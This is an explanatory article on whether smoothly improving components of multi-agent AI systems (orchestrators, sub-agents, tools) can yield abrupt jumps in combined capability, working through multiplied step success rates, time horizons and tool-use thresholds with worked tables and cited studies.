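# Whether smoothly improving AI components can produce abrupt jumps in combined capability

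## Components, combined systems and four meanings of a jump

A combined AI system consists of components that work together on one task, and its users judge it by the overall result. The components are usually a language model that plans, other models or programs that it calls, and a check on what they return. Developers can improve each component separately, and mostly do so gradually. Researchers disagree about whether the whole system must then improve gradually too, or whether it can stay nearly useless for years and then become good quickly. The answer affects how much warning people get, because a component is often easier to test than the whole system.

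Some of the disagreement is over the word "jump", which has at least four meanings in this debate. The same measurements can show a jump in one sense but not another.

### An example

Suppose somebody asks an AI system whether winters in Oslo have become shorter since 1950. A language model, the orchestrator, splits the question into parts. It sends a query to a search tool, which returns a file of daily temperatures. It then passes the file to a second model, specialised for coding, to count the freezing days in each year. The orchestrator checks the counts (400 freezing days in one year would indicate an error), requests a correction if needed, and writes the answer. The coding model is a sub-agent, a model that an orchestrator calls to do one part of a task. The search tool is also a component, but not a sub-agent.

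Research prototypes follow much the same pattern. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator divides a query into subtasks, tracks their dependencies, assigns each to an executor from a pool, merges the results, and either starts another round or returns an answer. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) can also act directly, and it calls sub-agents as it would any other tool. *MS-Eval* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the commercial products that now support delegation to sub-agents.

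The Oslo answer can be wrong if the search tool returns the record of a different weather station or the coding model counts days below zero Fahrenheit, and the check misses the mistake. So it helps to measure the components and the combined system separately.

### Measuring the parts and the whole

The per-step success rate, written *p*, is the probability that the system does one step correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as correct if the system handles its input correctly, even if that input was already wrong. If an earlier step chose the wrong weather station, correctly counting that station's freezing days is still a successful step. End-to-end success is the probability that the system gets the whole task right, and by this measure choosing the wrong station is a failure. Horizon length is the number of steps the system can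 complete without a mistake with a given probability, usually 50%.

Time horizon is different, although it sounds like the same thing. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate, again usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines it formally. Let *S*(*t*) be the system's average chance of success on tasks that take a human time *t*, and assume that it falls steadily as *t* grows. The time horizon at success rate *q* is the value of *t* at which *S*(*t*) = *q*, or *S*⁻¹(*q*).

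The time in this definition is how long a task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the figure as the time an AI can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

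METR also does not count repetition as added task length, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Horizon length, by contrast, can consist entirely of repetition. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. That step count cannot be converted into a duration comparable to METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

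### Four meanings of a jump

In mathematics, a jump is a discontinuity, a point where a curve moves from one value to another without passing through the values between. Measurements of AI models cannot establish a discontinuity, because developers release models one at a time, which leaves gaps between the data points. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got 1% correct, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. No model between 13 and 175 billion parameters was included, so the results are equally consistent with a sudden jump and a gradual rise. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) describes phase transitions in physics as mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts, and a combined AI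 system has a finite number of steps and sub-agents. People who speak of a discontinuity in AI nearly always mean something weaker than the mathematical definition.

People often use "jump" to mean steepness, where a small gain in a component's score goes with a large gain in the combined system's score. Steepness doesn't depend on how long the component takes to make its small gain, which could be a week or ten years.

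A break in a trend, by contrast, is a change in the pace of progress over calendar time. The trend studied is usually that of time horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought the pace might have picked up since 2024.

Finally, a jump can be a surprise, which depends on somebody's forecast as well as the result. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave 24 hours as her median guess for the longest at the end of that year. Within two months, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rough estimate of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. A forecaster who had expected faster growth might not have been surprised by the same estimate.

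### One invented curve

Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year. Each model takes ten times as much computation to train as the last and makes errors half as often on a single step. A combined system that runs on the model has to get 100 steps right in a row. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, the system succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

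| Year | Training compute | Error rate per step | *p* | End-to-end success | Horizon length (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 80% | under 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 5% | 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 8% | 27 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 28% | 55 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.63% | 99.38% | 53% | 111 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 99.69% | 73% | 221 |
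| 7 | 10,000,000 | 0.16% | 99.84% | 86% | 443 |

This is a jump in the sense of steepness. The first 15 percentage points of improvement in *p* add less than one point to end-to-end success, and the next five add about 85. The curve is still continuous, since the slope of *p*¹⁰⁰ never exceeds 100. It would be discontinuous only with infinitely many steps, when success would be zero for every *p* below 1 and jump to 1 at *p* = 1.

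There is also no break in trend, since the error rate halves and the horizon length doubles every year throughout. Whether an analyst is surprised depends on what information they have. Someone who has only the end-to-end scores for years 0 to 2 sees three numbers close to zero and would probably forecast another. With the error rates and the rule of multiplication, they could have calculated the year 5 score in year 1.

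If the laboratory instead finds a better training method in year 4 and reaches the error rate expected in year 7, end-to-end success rises from 8% to 86% in twelve months, and horizon length grows sixteenfold instead of doubling. This is a clear break in the trend over time, but on a plot of end-to-end success against *p*, every point still lies on the old curve.

### The choice of horizontal axis

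How steep the invented curve looks depends on the variable on the horizontal axis. If that variable is *p* on an ordinary scale, success stays near zero up to 95% and then rises sharply at the right-hand edge. If it is the error rate on a logarithmic scale, where each halving takes up the same width, the rise looks gradual, with success climbing from 8% to 73% over three halvings. Plotting success against the date gives the same gradual rise because the halvings come once a year, and so does plotting it against training compute on a logarithmic scale.

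Plotted against training compute on a linear scale, the system appears to show diminishing returns. It reaches 53% within the first hundredth of the axis and gains only 32 points over the rest. All of these charts are correct, but an argument about mechanism requires plotting against a component's accuracy or error rate, while someone planning for next year needs to plot against the date. If there are several components, one must also choose which component's accuracy to use.

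The vertical axis can also mislead. Sinha and colleagues point out that horizon length can keep doubling while the gains in step accuracy shrink towards zero, as happens in the table. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's time-horizon results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely more difficult for the AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

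### Where the dispute began

The current debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which has more than 5,500 citations according to *Emergence* (2025). Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their charts, scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above that level. In arithmetic, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations.

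They added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The definition therefore ties a steep rise to a surprise, but one can occur without the other, as the analyst with the error rates shows. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this gives the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent.

Wei and colleagues plotted performance against training compute, then against the number of parameters and, for one benchmark, against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The curves looked alike only because the three quantities had moved together in the models they studied, which need not happen in other models. For example, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks on which LaMDA and GPT-3, each more than twice its size, did not. The number of parameters at which an ability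 appears is therefore not fixed, and Wei and colleagues advised treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

Two other passages bear more directly on combined systems. Wei and colleagues extended the term from abilities to techniques that help a large model but do nothing for a small one, or harm it. For example, prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. A tool could also help only large models. For future work, they suggested an artificial task composed of several sub-tasks, which researchers could use to measure how each sub-task improves with scale and whether the combination appears suddenly.

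The idea of emergence came from Anderson's essay, by way of the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Anderson was arguing against the belief that whoever knows the laws of elementary particles can rebuild the rest of science from them. He held that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own. Physicists had every fundamental law needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before they explained it. The essay is not mainly about speed, and Krakauer and colleagues insist that emergence in this older sense requires no abrupt change, only a new and simpler description that works at the larger scale. Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from scale and "phase transition" only for sharp changes, whereas Wei and colleagues used both terms for the same charts.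 Anderson's essay gives good reason to test a combined system as a whole, but much less reason to expect its capability to jump.

Researchers hold four positions on these jumps. The first is that the success rates of a long task's steps multiply, so small gains in an already reliable component become large gains in the whole. The second is that an orchestrator gains little from a stronger tool until it can delegate well and recognise a good result, and then gains a great deal at once. The third is that systems whose components vote, check one another's work or build on shared findings have critical points, where a slight improvement can determine whether errors die out or spread. The fourth, opposing position is that the jump lies in the metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score, because an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden.

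## The case from multiplied success rates

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, made this argument in a 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. He thought AI agents had not taken off because they lacked "nines of reliability", the difference between a success rate of 90% and one of 99% or 99.9%. An agent has to complete many small tasks in a row, and with a 90% success rate on each, it soon fails one. Agents therefore "might follow more of a step function". The next increase in model size could add the missing nine, even if the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) hardly fell. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, the other guest, pointed out that the same multiplication of success rates underlies the view that such jumps result from how performance is scored.

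The calculation is the same as for the invented curve, but with *n* steps instead of 100, so the end-to-end success rate is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate on each step. Engineers call this a series system. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, borrow it from classical reliability theory to compare language models for use in agents. In their example, a customer-service task takes 20 steps. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes the task 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 82% of the time. A difference of four percentage points per step therefore produces a difference of 46 points in task completion.

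*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) shows how success rates fall as tasks get longer. At 99% per step, success is 90.4% for 10 steps, 36.6% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9% raises success on the 100-step task to 90.5%. This is the kind of jump Douglas had in mind, where a gain of less than one percentage point in the component turns a system that fails about two times out of three into one that mostly works.

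Researchers have also used the idea to explain what happens inside a single model during training. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studies diffusion models, a type of image generator, and treats a composite ability as requiring all of its elementary abilities at once. The chance that the model has the composite ability by a given point in training is then the product of the chances that it has each elementary one, which stays low for a while and then rises quickly. The curve from this toy calculation closely resembled the learning curves of the real image generators.

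### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round. They fix the success rate, *s*, and ask how long a task the model can complete at that rate. Their Proposition 1 assumes, like the invented curve, that step accuracy is independent and constant and that the model never corrects itself. A task of *H* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and so

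*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*),

rounded up to a whole step. For a success rate of 50%, and *p* close to 1, this is approximately 0.69 / (1 − *p*). A model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a horizon length of 69 steps, and one that makes an error on 0.1% has a horizon length of 693.

The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun had made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". People usually take the formula the same way, as a reason why long tasks go wrong. Sinha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from it. When accuracy is close to perfect, a fixed gain in *p* lengthens the horizon in proportion to 1 / (1 − *p*)². Raising accuracy by 0.01 percentage points adds less than one step to the horizon of a model at 99%, but 77 steps for a model at 99.9%.

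This matters to them because most benchmarks consist of short questions. Since horizon length can keep doubling while the gains in *p* shrink, anyone who watched only a short benchmark would conclude that progress was running out. Employers often pay people for their time, so if the value of an AI system also depends on the length of task it can finish, further spending on computing power may be worthwhile even when short benchmarks have flattened. (The proposition is meant as an illustration, and in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues step accuracy did not stay constant.)

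Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of horizon length as hyperbolic and point to a sharp rise beyond 80% step accuracy. Both descriptions suit their chart, which has *p* on the horizontal axis, but they are easy to misread as descriptions of growth over time. "Hyperbolic" here means that horizon length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it goes to infinity as *p* goes to 1. Horizon length would go to infinity on a particular date if *p* rose by a fixed number of points every year until it reached 100%. If errors instead shrink by a fixed proportion every year, horizon length grows exponentially and stays finite.

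Nothing special happens in the formula at 80%, where the horizon length is about three steps. On a chart with a vertical axis running to 10,000 steps, the same curve would look almost flat until well past 99%, and the bend would appear there instead.

A user's requirements can create a real threshold. Someone who wants an agent to change airline bookings may insist on 90% success, because a wrong change is hard to undo. Siraj and Barbati calculate that a model with 95% step accuracy meets that standard only on tasks of up to 2 steps, and one with 99% on tasks of up to 10. A small improvement in step accuracy could therefore change the user's decision about whether to use the agent for a task, even though the system's success rate rose smoothly.

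### Components with different success rates

Under the same assumptions, a system whose components have different success rates has an end-to-end success rate of *p*₁^*n*₁ × *p*₂^*n*₂ × ..., where *p*ᵢ is the success rate of component *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of times the system uses it. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives this rule for several arrangements of agents. For agents in sequence, it multiplies their success rates. For a loop in which two agents must both be right in each of *K* rounds, it multiplies their rates and raises the product to the power *K*.

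*GraphFlow* (2026) reports a pilot of automated clinical workflows in which the step that creates an order in an electronic health record succeeded in 97.08% of attempts. If failures were independent, ten such calls would all succeed 74% of the time, and 24 would all succeed less than half the time. Actual workflows can do better or worse, because a retry or a member of staff can rescue a failed call, and a shared outage can stop several calls together.

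It is often easier to count failures than successes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(success) = *n*₁ × (−ln *p*₁) + *n*₂ × (−ln *p*₂) + ...

When errors are rare, each term is roughly the average number of errors its component makes per run. Suppose the system from the Oslo example now has to write a full report on European winters. The orchestrator makes 50 decisions at 99% accuracy, the coding model does 20 jobs at 95%, and the search tool answers 5 queries at 98%. Their terms are 0.50, 1.03 and 0.10, which add up to 1.63, so the chance of a correct report is e^(−1.63), or 20%.

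Halving the coding model's error rate raises the system's success rate from 20% to 33%. A perfect coding model would raise it only to 55%, because the orchestrator and the search tool would still make their usual errors. A perfect search tool would raise it only to 22%. How much the system's success rate rises therefore depends on which component improves, and perfecting a component that causes few of the failures has little effect. Going from 10% to 90% usually requires several components to improve.

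The formula also covers an ability that the system lacks. If one necessary step succeeds 1% of the time, perfecting all the others leaves the overall success rate at 1%. If developers then raise that step's rate to 90%, the overall rate also rises to 90%. The overall rate rises no more steeply than the step's rate, so multiplication contributes nothing to the jump.

Douglas came to doubt that missing nines had been the main obstacle. In a second interview in 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, he said that his earlier description was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them". He now thought that coding agents could handle hard problems with a well-defined scope, but struggled when they lacked context, had to change many files at once, or had to discover what the task required. Bricken still favoured the explanation based on missing nines. If Douglas's later view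 is right, the agents of 2025 were limited less by many small errors than by a few missing abilities, which the *p*ⁿ argument does little to explain.

### The same rise measured in errors

For tasks that do consist of many similar steps, the formula gives exact figures for the rise from 10% to 90% success.

| Steps in the task | *p* at 10% success | *p* at 90% success | Gain in *p* | Errors per 10,000 steps | Fall in error rate |
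|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 99.0% | 19.5 points | 2,057 to 105 | 19.6-fold |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2.2 points | 228 to 10.5 | 21.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.99% | 0.22 points | 23 to 1.05 | 21.8-fold |

When a task gets ten times longer, the range of *p* over which the system goes from usually failing to usually succeeding gets about ten times narrower. The argument for jumps rests on this observation, which is correct. In a task with a thousand steps, a system whose component is 99.77% accurate at each step fails nine times in ten, and improving the component by less than a quarter of a percentage point makes the system succeed nine times in ten. The component would probably get a perfect score on a benchmark of 200 short questions after that improvement, and quite possibly before it too.

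In the fall of the error rate, though, the three tasks are almost alike. The sum of logarithms explains why. End-to-end success depends only on *n* × (−ln *p*), roughly the average number of errors per run. For 10% success this number must be −ln(0.1), or 2.30, and for 90% it must be −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The ratio of the two is ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9, and *n* has dropped out. So the failure rate has to fall about 22-fold, or by 4.5 successive halvings, however long the task is. (The result is exact if one measures the failure rate as −ln *p*. The ordinary error rate, 1 − *p*, gives slightly smaller ratios for short tasks, as in the table.)

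A longer task delays the rise in success rate but doesn't make it faster. In the invented laboratory, which halves its error rate once a year, success on the 10-step task rises from 10% to 90% between about year 0 and year 4. The same rise happens between year 3 and the middle of year 7 for the 100-step task, and between the middle of year 6 and year 11 for the 1,000-step task. Each tenfold increase in length requires about 3.3 more halvings before the rise starts.

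*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) contains a similar result for skills within one model. If scaling divides a model's loss by *k*, the theory predicts that the larger model will have the same performance curve on combinations of *k* skills as the smaller one had on single skills. Larger combinations therefore need more scaling to reach the same performance. The paper estimates that a model that is reasonably good at single skills becomes as good at pairs after a tenfold increase in scale, and at groups of four after another tenfold increase. These are lower bounds, so real gains could be larger.

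The formula also limits how much any one improvement can raise end-to-end success, whatever the task length. Halving the failure rate changes success from *S* to √*S*, a gain of at most 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%. Cutting errors tenfold (an extra nine of reliability) can add at most 70 points, from about 8% to 77%.

So the claim that a small gain in a component becomes a large gain in the whole depends on counting the small gain in percentage points. Moving from 97.7% to 99.9% is a gain of only 2.2 points, but it requires eliminating 95 of every 100 errors, which may be very hard. In the invented laboratory, each halving of the error rate takes ten times as much computation, so the full gain would need about 28,000 times as much. Other developers might find a way to remove errors with far less computation, a possibility the formula neither supports nor rules out.

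### From halvings to months

Converting halvings of error to calendar time requires a measured pace of improvement, and the best-known measurements use minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connects the two by supposing that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that it has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, provided it has not already failed. The chance of success is then the same whether an hour's work is described as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

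Under this model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, and the horizons at other success rates are fixed multiples of it. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since concluded that agents' hazards probably fall as a task goes on. The constant hazard is still useful here as the continuous version of *p*ⁿ.

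If the hazard halves, every time horizon doubles, whatever success rate defines it, so the doubling time for horizons is also the halving time for the hazard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the hazard halved at that pace, success on one task would rise from 10% to 90% in 4.45 halvings, or about 16 months. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found, it would take 31 months.

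For a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, the model gives a 10% chance of success when the 50% time horizon is about 2.4 hours and a 90% chance when it is about 53 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the success rate never rises by more than about seven percentage points a month, and it rises fastest at 37%. Ord calculated that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about two more years if the horizon doubles every seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it takes about one year.

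Combining components cannot speed up this rise if the overall success rate is simply the product of the components' success rates. The total failure rate is then a sum of the components' failure rates, and a sum cannot fall proportionally faster than its fastest-falling part. If the coding model's errors halve every 3.6 months and the orchestrator's halve every year, the rise takes longer than 16 months, and the orchestrator causes a growing share of the remaining failures.

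Repeated attempts speed up the rise from 10% to 90%, because the system no longer needs every step of one particular attempt to go right. Siraj and Barbati calculate that with three attempts, each needs only a 54% chance of success for the task to get done 90% of the time. The rise then takes 2.4 halvings, or just under nine months at the faster pace. This assumes that attempts fail independently, that failed ones do no harm, and that something can reliably tell when an attempt has succeeded.

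Multiplying success rates alone produces a steep curve but no discontinuity, and the curve is abrupt in time only if the components' errors fall fast. What users see also depends on how often developers release models. If a laboratory halved its failure rate every 3.6 months but released only one model a year, errors would fall tenfold between releases, and success on a task of the right length would rise from 8% to 77% in a single release. If the failure rate halved only once a year, each annual release could raise the success rate on any task by at most 25 percentage points.

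## The case from an orchestrator that becomes able to use a stronger tool

According to the argument from tool use, improving one component can have no effect until another is good enough, whereas when success rates multiply, improving any component helps at least a little. In the Oslo example, the orchestrator gains nothing from the search tool unless it calls the tool when it needs to, asks for the right weather station and years, and notices if the file it gets back is for somewhere else. Until it can do this reliably, it does better without the tool, and developers can improve the tool for years without affecting the answers. Once the orchestrator is good enough, it can start to benefit from all those improvements.

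### A formula with a threshold

Take an orchestrator that solves 30% of some set of tasks on its own, and call this rate *a*. It can also solve them with a tool, which takes *k* = 4 calls per task. It handles each call correctly with probability *r*, which covers deciding to make the call, wording the request and judging the reply. If all four calls go right, the task succeeds with probability *s*, the quality of the tool. An orchestrator that always picks the better method then has

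end-to-end success = max(*a*, *s* × *r*⁴).

At *r* = 0.70, all four calls go right only 24% of the time. A tool of quality 0.5 would give 12% success and one of quality 0.9 would give 22%. Both are below the 30% the orchestrator achieves alone, so it doesn't use the tool and improving the tool has no effect. At *r* = 0.95, the same improvement raises success from 41% to 73%.

| *r* | Success, tool quality 0.5 | Success, tool quality 0.9 | Gain from the better tool |
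|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 0.76 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 30% | 37% | 7 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 47% | 17 |
| 0.90 | 33% | 59% | 26 |
| 0.95 | 41% | 73% | 33 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 90% | 40 |

The tool starts to help when *r* exceeds (*a*/*s*)^(1/*k*). For *s* = 0.9, this threshold is the fourth root of one third, or about 0.76. Even a perfect tool would not help if *r* were below 0.74.

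The success curve bends at the threshold but does not jump. Just below 0.76, an extra percentage point of *r* adds nothing to success, while just above it an extra point adds about 1.6 points. The curve is steepest at the highest values of *r*, where each point adds 3.6. The bend is sharper for tasks that need more calls. With 20 calls, the threshold is about 0.95, and each point of *r* just above it adds 6.3 points of success.

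The stored-up gain therefore appears gradually. For success to rise from 30% to 73%, the orchestrator's error rate per call has to fall from 24% to 5%, a little over two halvings. If the error rate halved every seven months, this would take about 16 months.

The threshold also depends on how well the orchestrator does alone. A tool of quality 0.9 is worth using once *r* reaches 0.49 if *a* is 0.05, but only once *r* reaches 0.90 if *a* is 0.60. A new model that is better at everything has a higher *r* but also a higher *a*, so it may gain less from the tool than its predecessor did.

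### What would turn the bend into a leap

Success can jump only if something changes in a single step, such as the release of a new model, as with multiplied success rates. If each new orchestrator makes half as many errors per call as the last, *r* might go from 0.70 to 0.85 and then to 0.925, and success with the better tool from 30% to 47% and then to 66%. A company that skips the middle release would go from 30% to 66% on the day it upgrades.

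A new tool can have the same effect if the orchestrator is already competent. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.7 on a hard set of mathematics problems with tools it had written itself, and 38.8 with tools from a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write tools. This was the largest gain among the groups of tasks tested.

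Users can also cause a jump by turning a tool on late. If a user makes the orchestrator use the tool of quality 0.9 every time when *r* is 0.70, success falls from 30% to 22%, so the user turns the tool off. If they turn it back on when *r* is 0.90, success jumps from 30% to 59%, although it could have risen gradually as *r* improved.

Sometimes a technical setting determines how often a model uses its tools. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained language models to call tools, such as a calculator or a Wikipedia search, while writing text. Without tools, one model got 18.9% of a set of general-knowledge questions right. When it could start a tool call only if that was its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), it called a tool for 8.5% of the questions and got 19.3% right. When the same model, with the same tools, could start a call if that was among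 its three most likely next tokens, it called a tool for 99.3% of the questions and got 26.3% right.

Prompt wording can matter even more. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often models called a tool under different wordings. For Qwen2.5-72B, one of Alibaba's open models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 97 to 99 percentage points, depending on the subject. For three newer Qwen3 models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, the gap was at most 8 points. Rewording a prompt could thus take some systems from almost never using a tool to almost always using it.

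### The size at which tools start to help

Schick and colleagues also tested how large models need to be to benefit from tools. They trained five models, with 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. The two smallest models did about as well without the tools as with them, except for the Wikipedia search, which Schick and colleagues suggested is easier to use. The other tools began to help at around 775 million parameters, and the benefit was large by 6.7 billion. In the main experiments, which used more tools, the largest model scored between 6% and 15% on three sets of mathematics problems without tool calls and between 29% and 44% with them.

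One would expect this result if harder tools had higher thresholds. But each model was at least twice as large as the one before, so a benefit that grew gradually from almost nothing could also look like a threshold.

Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, used smaller steps and found no such threshold. The task was to find the functions in a body of code that programmers had changed to fix a reported problem. Nine models attempted 500 such tasks, five times each, with plain text search. They then did the same with two more kinds of tool, a search by meaning and a graph of how the parts of the code refer to one another. Bellam fixed the main hypotheses and tests before drawing the tasks. Six of the models were from the Qwen3 family:

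| Parameters | Plain search | With the extra tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 points |
| 1.7 billion | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 |
| 4 billion | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 |
| 8 billion | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 |
| 14 billion | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 |
| 32 billion | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.) Even the smallest model benefited, partly because the tools helped it format its answers. It gave at least one correctly formatted location in only 7% of its attempts with plain search, compared with 32% when it had tools that printed locations it could copy.

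In another experiment, Bellam inserted the correct location into search results that the models saw before they began. The 1.7-billion model submitted the correct answer after seeing it about a fifth as often as the 32-billion model did, and the 4-billion model about three fifths as often. This rate comes close to measuring part of *r*, the ability to use what a tool returns, and it rose considerably with model size. But the 32-billion model also usually came across the right code with plain search, so the extra tools helped it less. Together, these trends can explain why the benefit was greatest in the middle of the range, though the differences between neighbouring models are mostly within the margin of error.

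Bellam also tested placebo tools that looked the same but returned random code. Most models did about as well with them as with plain search, but Qwen3-1.7B lost 2 percentage points and the smallest model from Google's Gemma family lost 4. The formula leaves out these losses because it assumes that an orchestrator ignores any tool that lowers its performance.

A model can also appear to be below a size threshold when it actually lacks suitable training. In *VectraYX-Nano*, Santillana (2026) trained two small Spanish-language models for cybersecurity, with 42 million and 260 million parameters. The test had 200 questions, each requiring one of five tools, and an answer counted as correct if the model's first call named the right tool. Both models scored zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Further training on 296 examples, mostly of tool use, left the smaller model at zero. Training on 2,801 examples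 instead raised the average score to 14.5% for the smaller model and 44.5% for the larger one.

Santillana concluded that the zeros came from too few tool examples and were "not a capacity gate". The number of examples cannot be the whole explanation, since the ordinary fine-tuning had already included 6,327, about a tenth of the total. They may have had little effect because the other nine tenths trained the models to begin with prose. Santillana found that, after the training on 296 examples, the smaller model had a 65% probability of beginning a reply with the Spanish word "En" and a probability under 0.1% of beginning with the marker for a tool call. The scoring rule also helped keep the result at zero, because some replies contained fragments of a call without the marker, and the test did not count these.

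The scores behind these averages varied widely. Santillana trained each model four times on the 2,801 examples, changing only the random seed. The larger model scored 10%, 60%, 54% and 54%, and the smaller one between 10% and 22%. A researcher who had trained each model once could have found no difference between them or a sixfold one.

### Recognising that a tool would help

Most tests of tool use tell the model what each tool does. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, studied whether models discover a useful tool without being told. They divide success into parts:

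*S* = *C* × *R* × *E* + *G*

*C* is the chance that a model gathers the parts needed to build a tool. *R*, called recognition, is the chance that it then builds the tool, and *E* is the chance that it succeeds after building it. *G* is the chance that it succeeds without building the tool. If *R* is close to zero, improving the tool has almost no effect, however well the model could use it.

In one experiment, models had to do long division and were given 4 to 20 tools with uninformative names and descriptions. Only one of the tools gave the answer. Recognition here means calling that tool, since there was nothing to build. In the Qwen3.5 family, recognition fell from 29% at 2 billion parameters to 10% at 4 billion, 5% at 9 billion and 2% at 27 billion. Overall success nevertheless rose from 46% to 88%, because the larger models could do the division themselves. The largest model solved 157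 of 180 problems itself, so it had a high *a* and little need for a tool.

The older Qwen3-32B solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it found the working tool only 6% of the time. When Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues added to the prompt that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without revealing which, the rate rose to 85%. This is a clear case of a gain that was already available and needed only one added sentence. However, the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and tools outside such experiments usually come with useful descriptions.

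### Whether better orchestrators gain more from better tools

In the formula, raising the quality of a tool from *s*₁ to *s*₂ adds (*s*₂ − *s*₁) × *r*ᵏ to success once both versions are worth using. A better tool should therefore increase success more when the orchestrator is better. Testing this requires varying both the tool and the orchestrator.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the size of an orchestrator's sub-agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require skills such as searching the web and reading files. The sub-agents were a web searcher, a coder and a file reader. When an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator answered without first reasoning in writing, it scored 7.9% with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters, 12.7% with 8 billion and 13.3% with 32 billion. When it reasoned first, the scores were 23.0%,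 23.0% and 23.6%.

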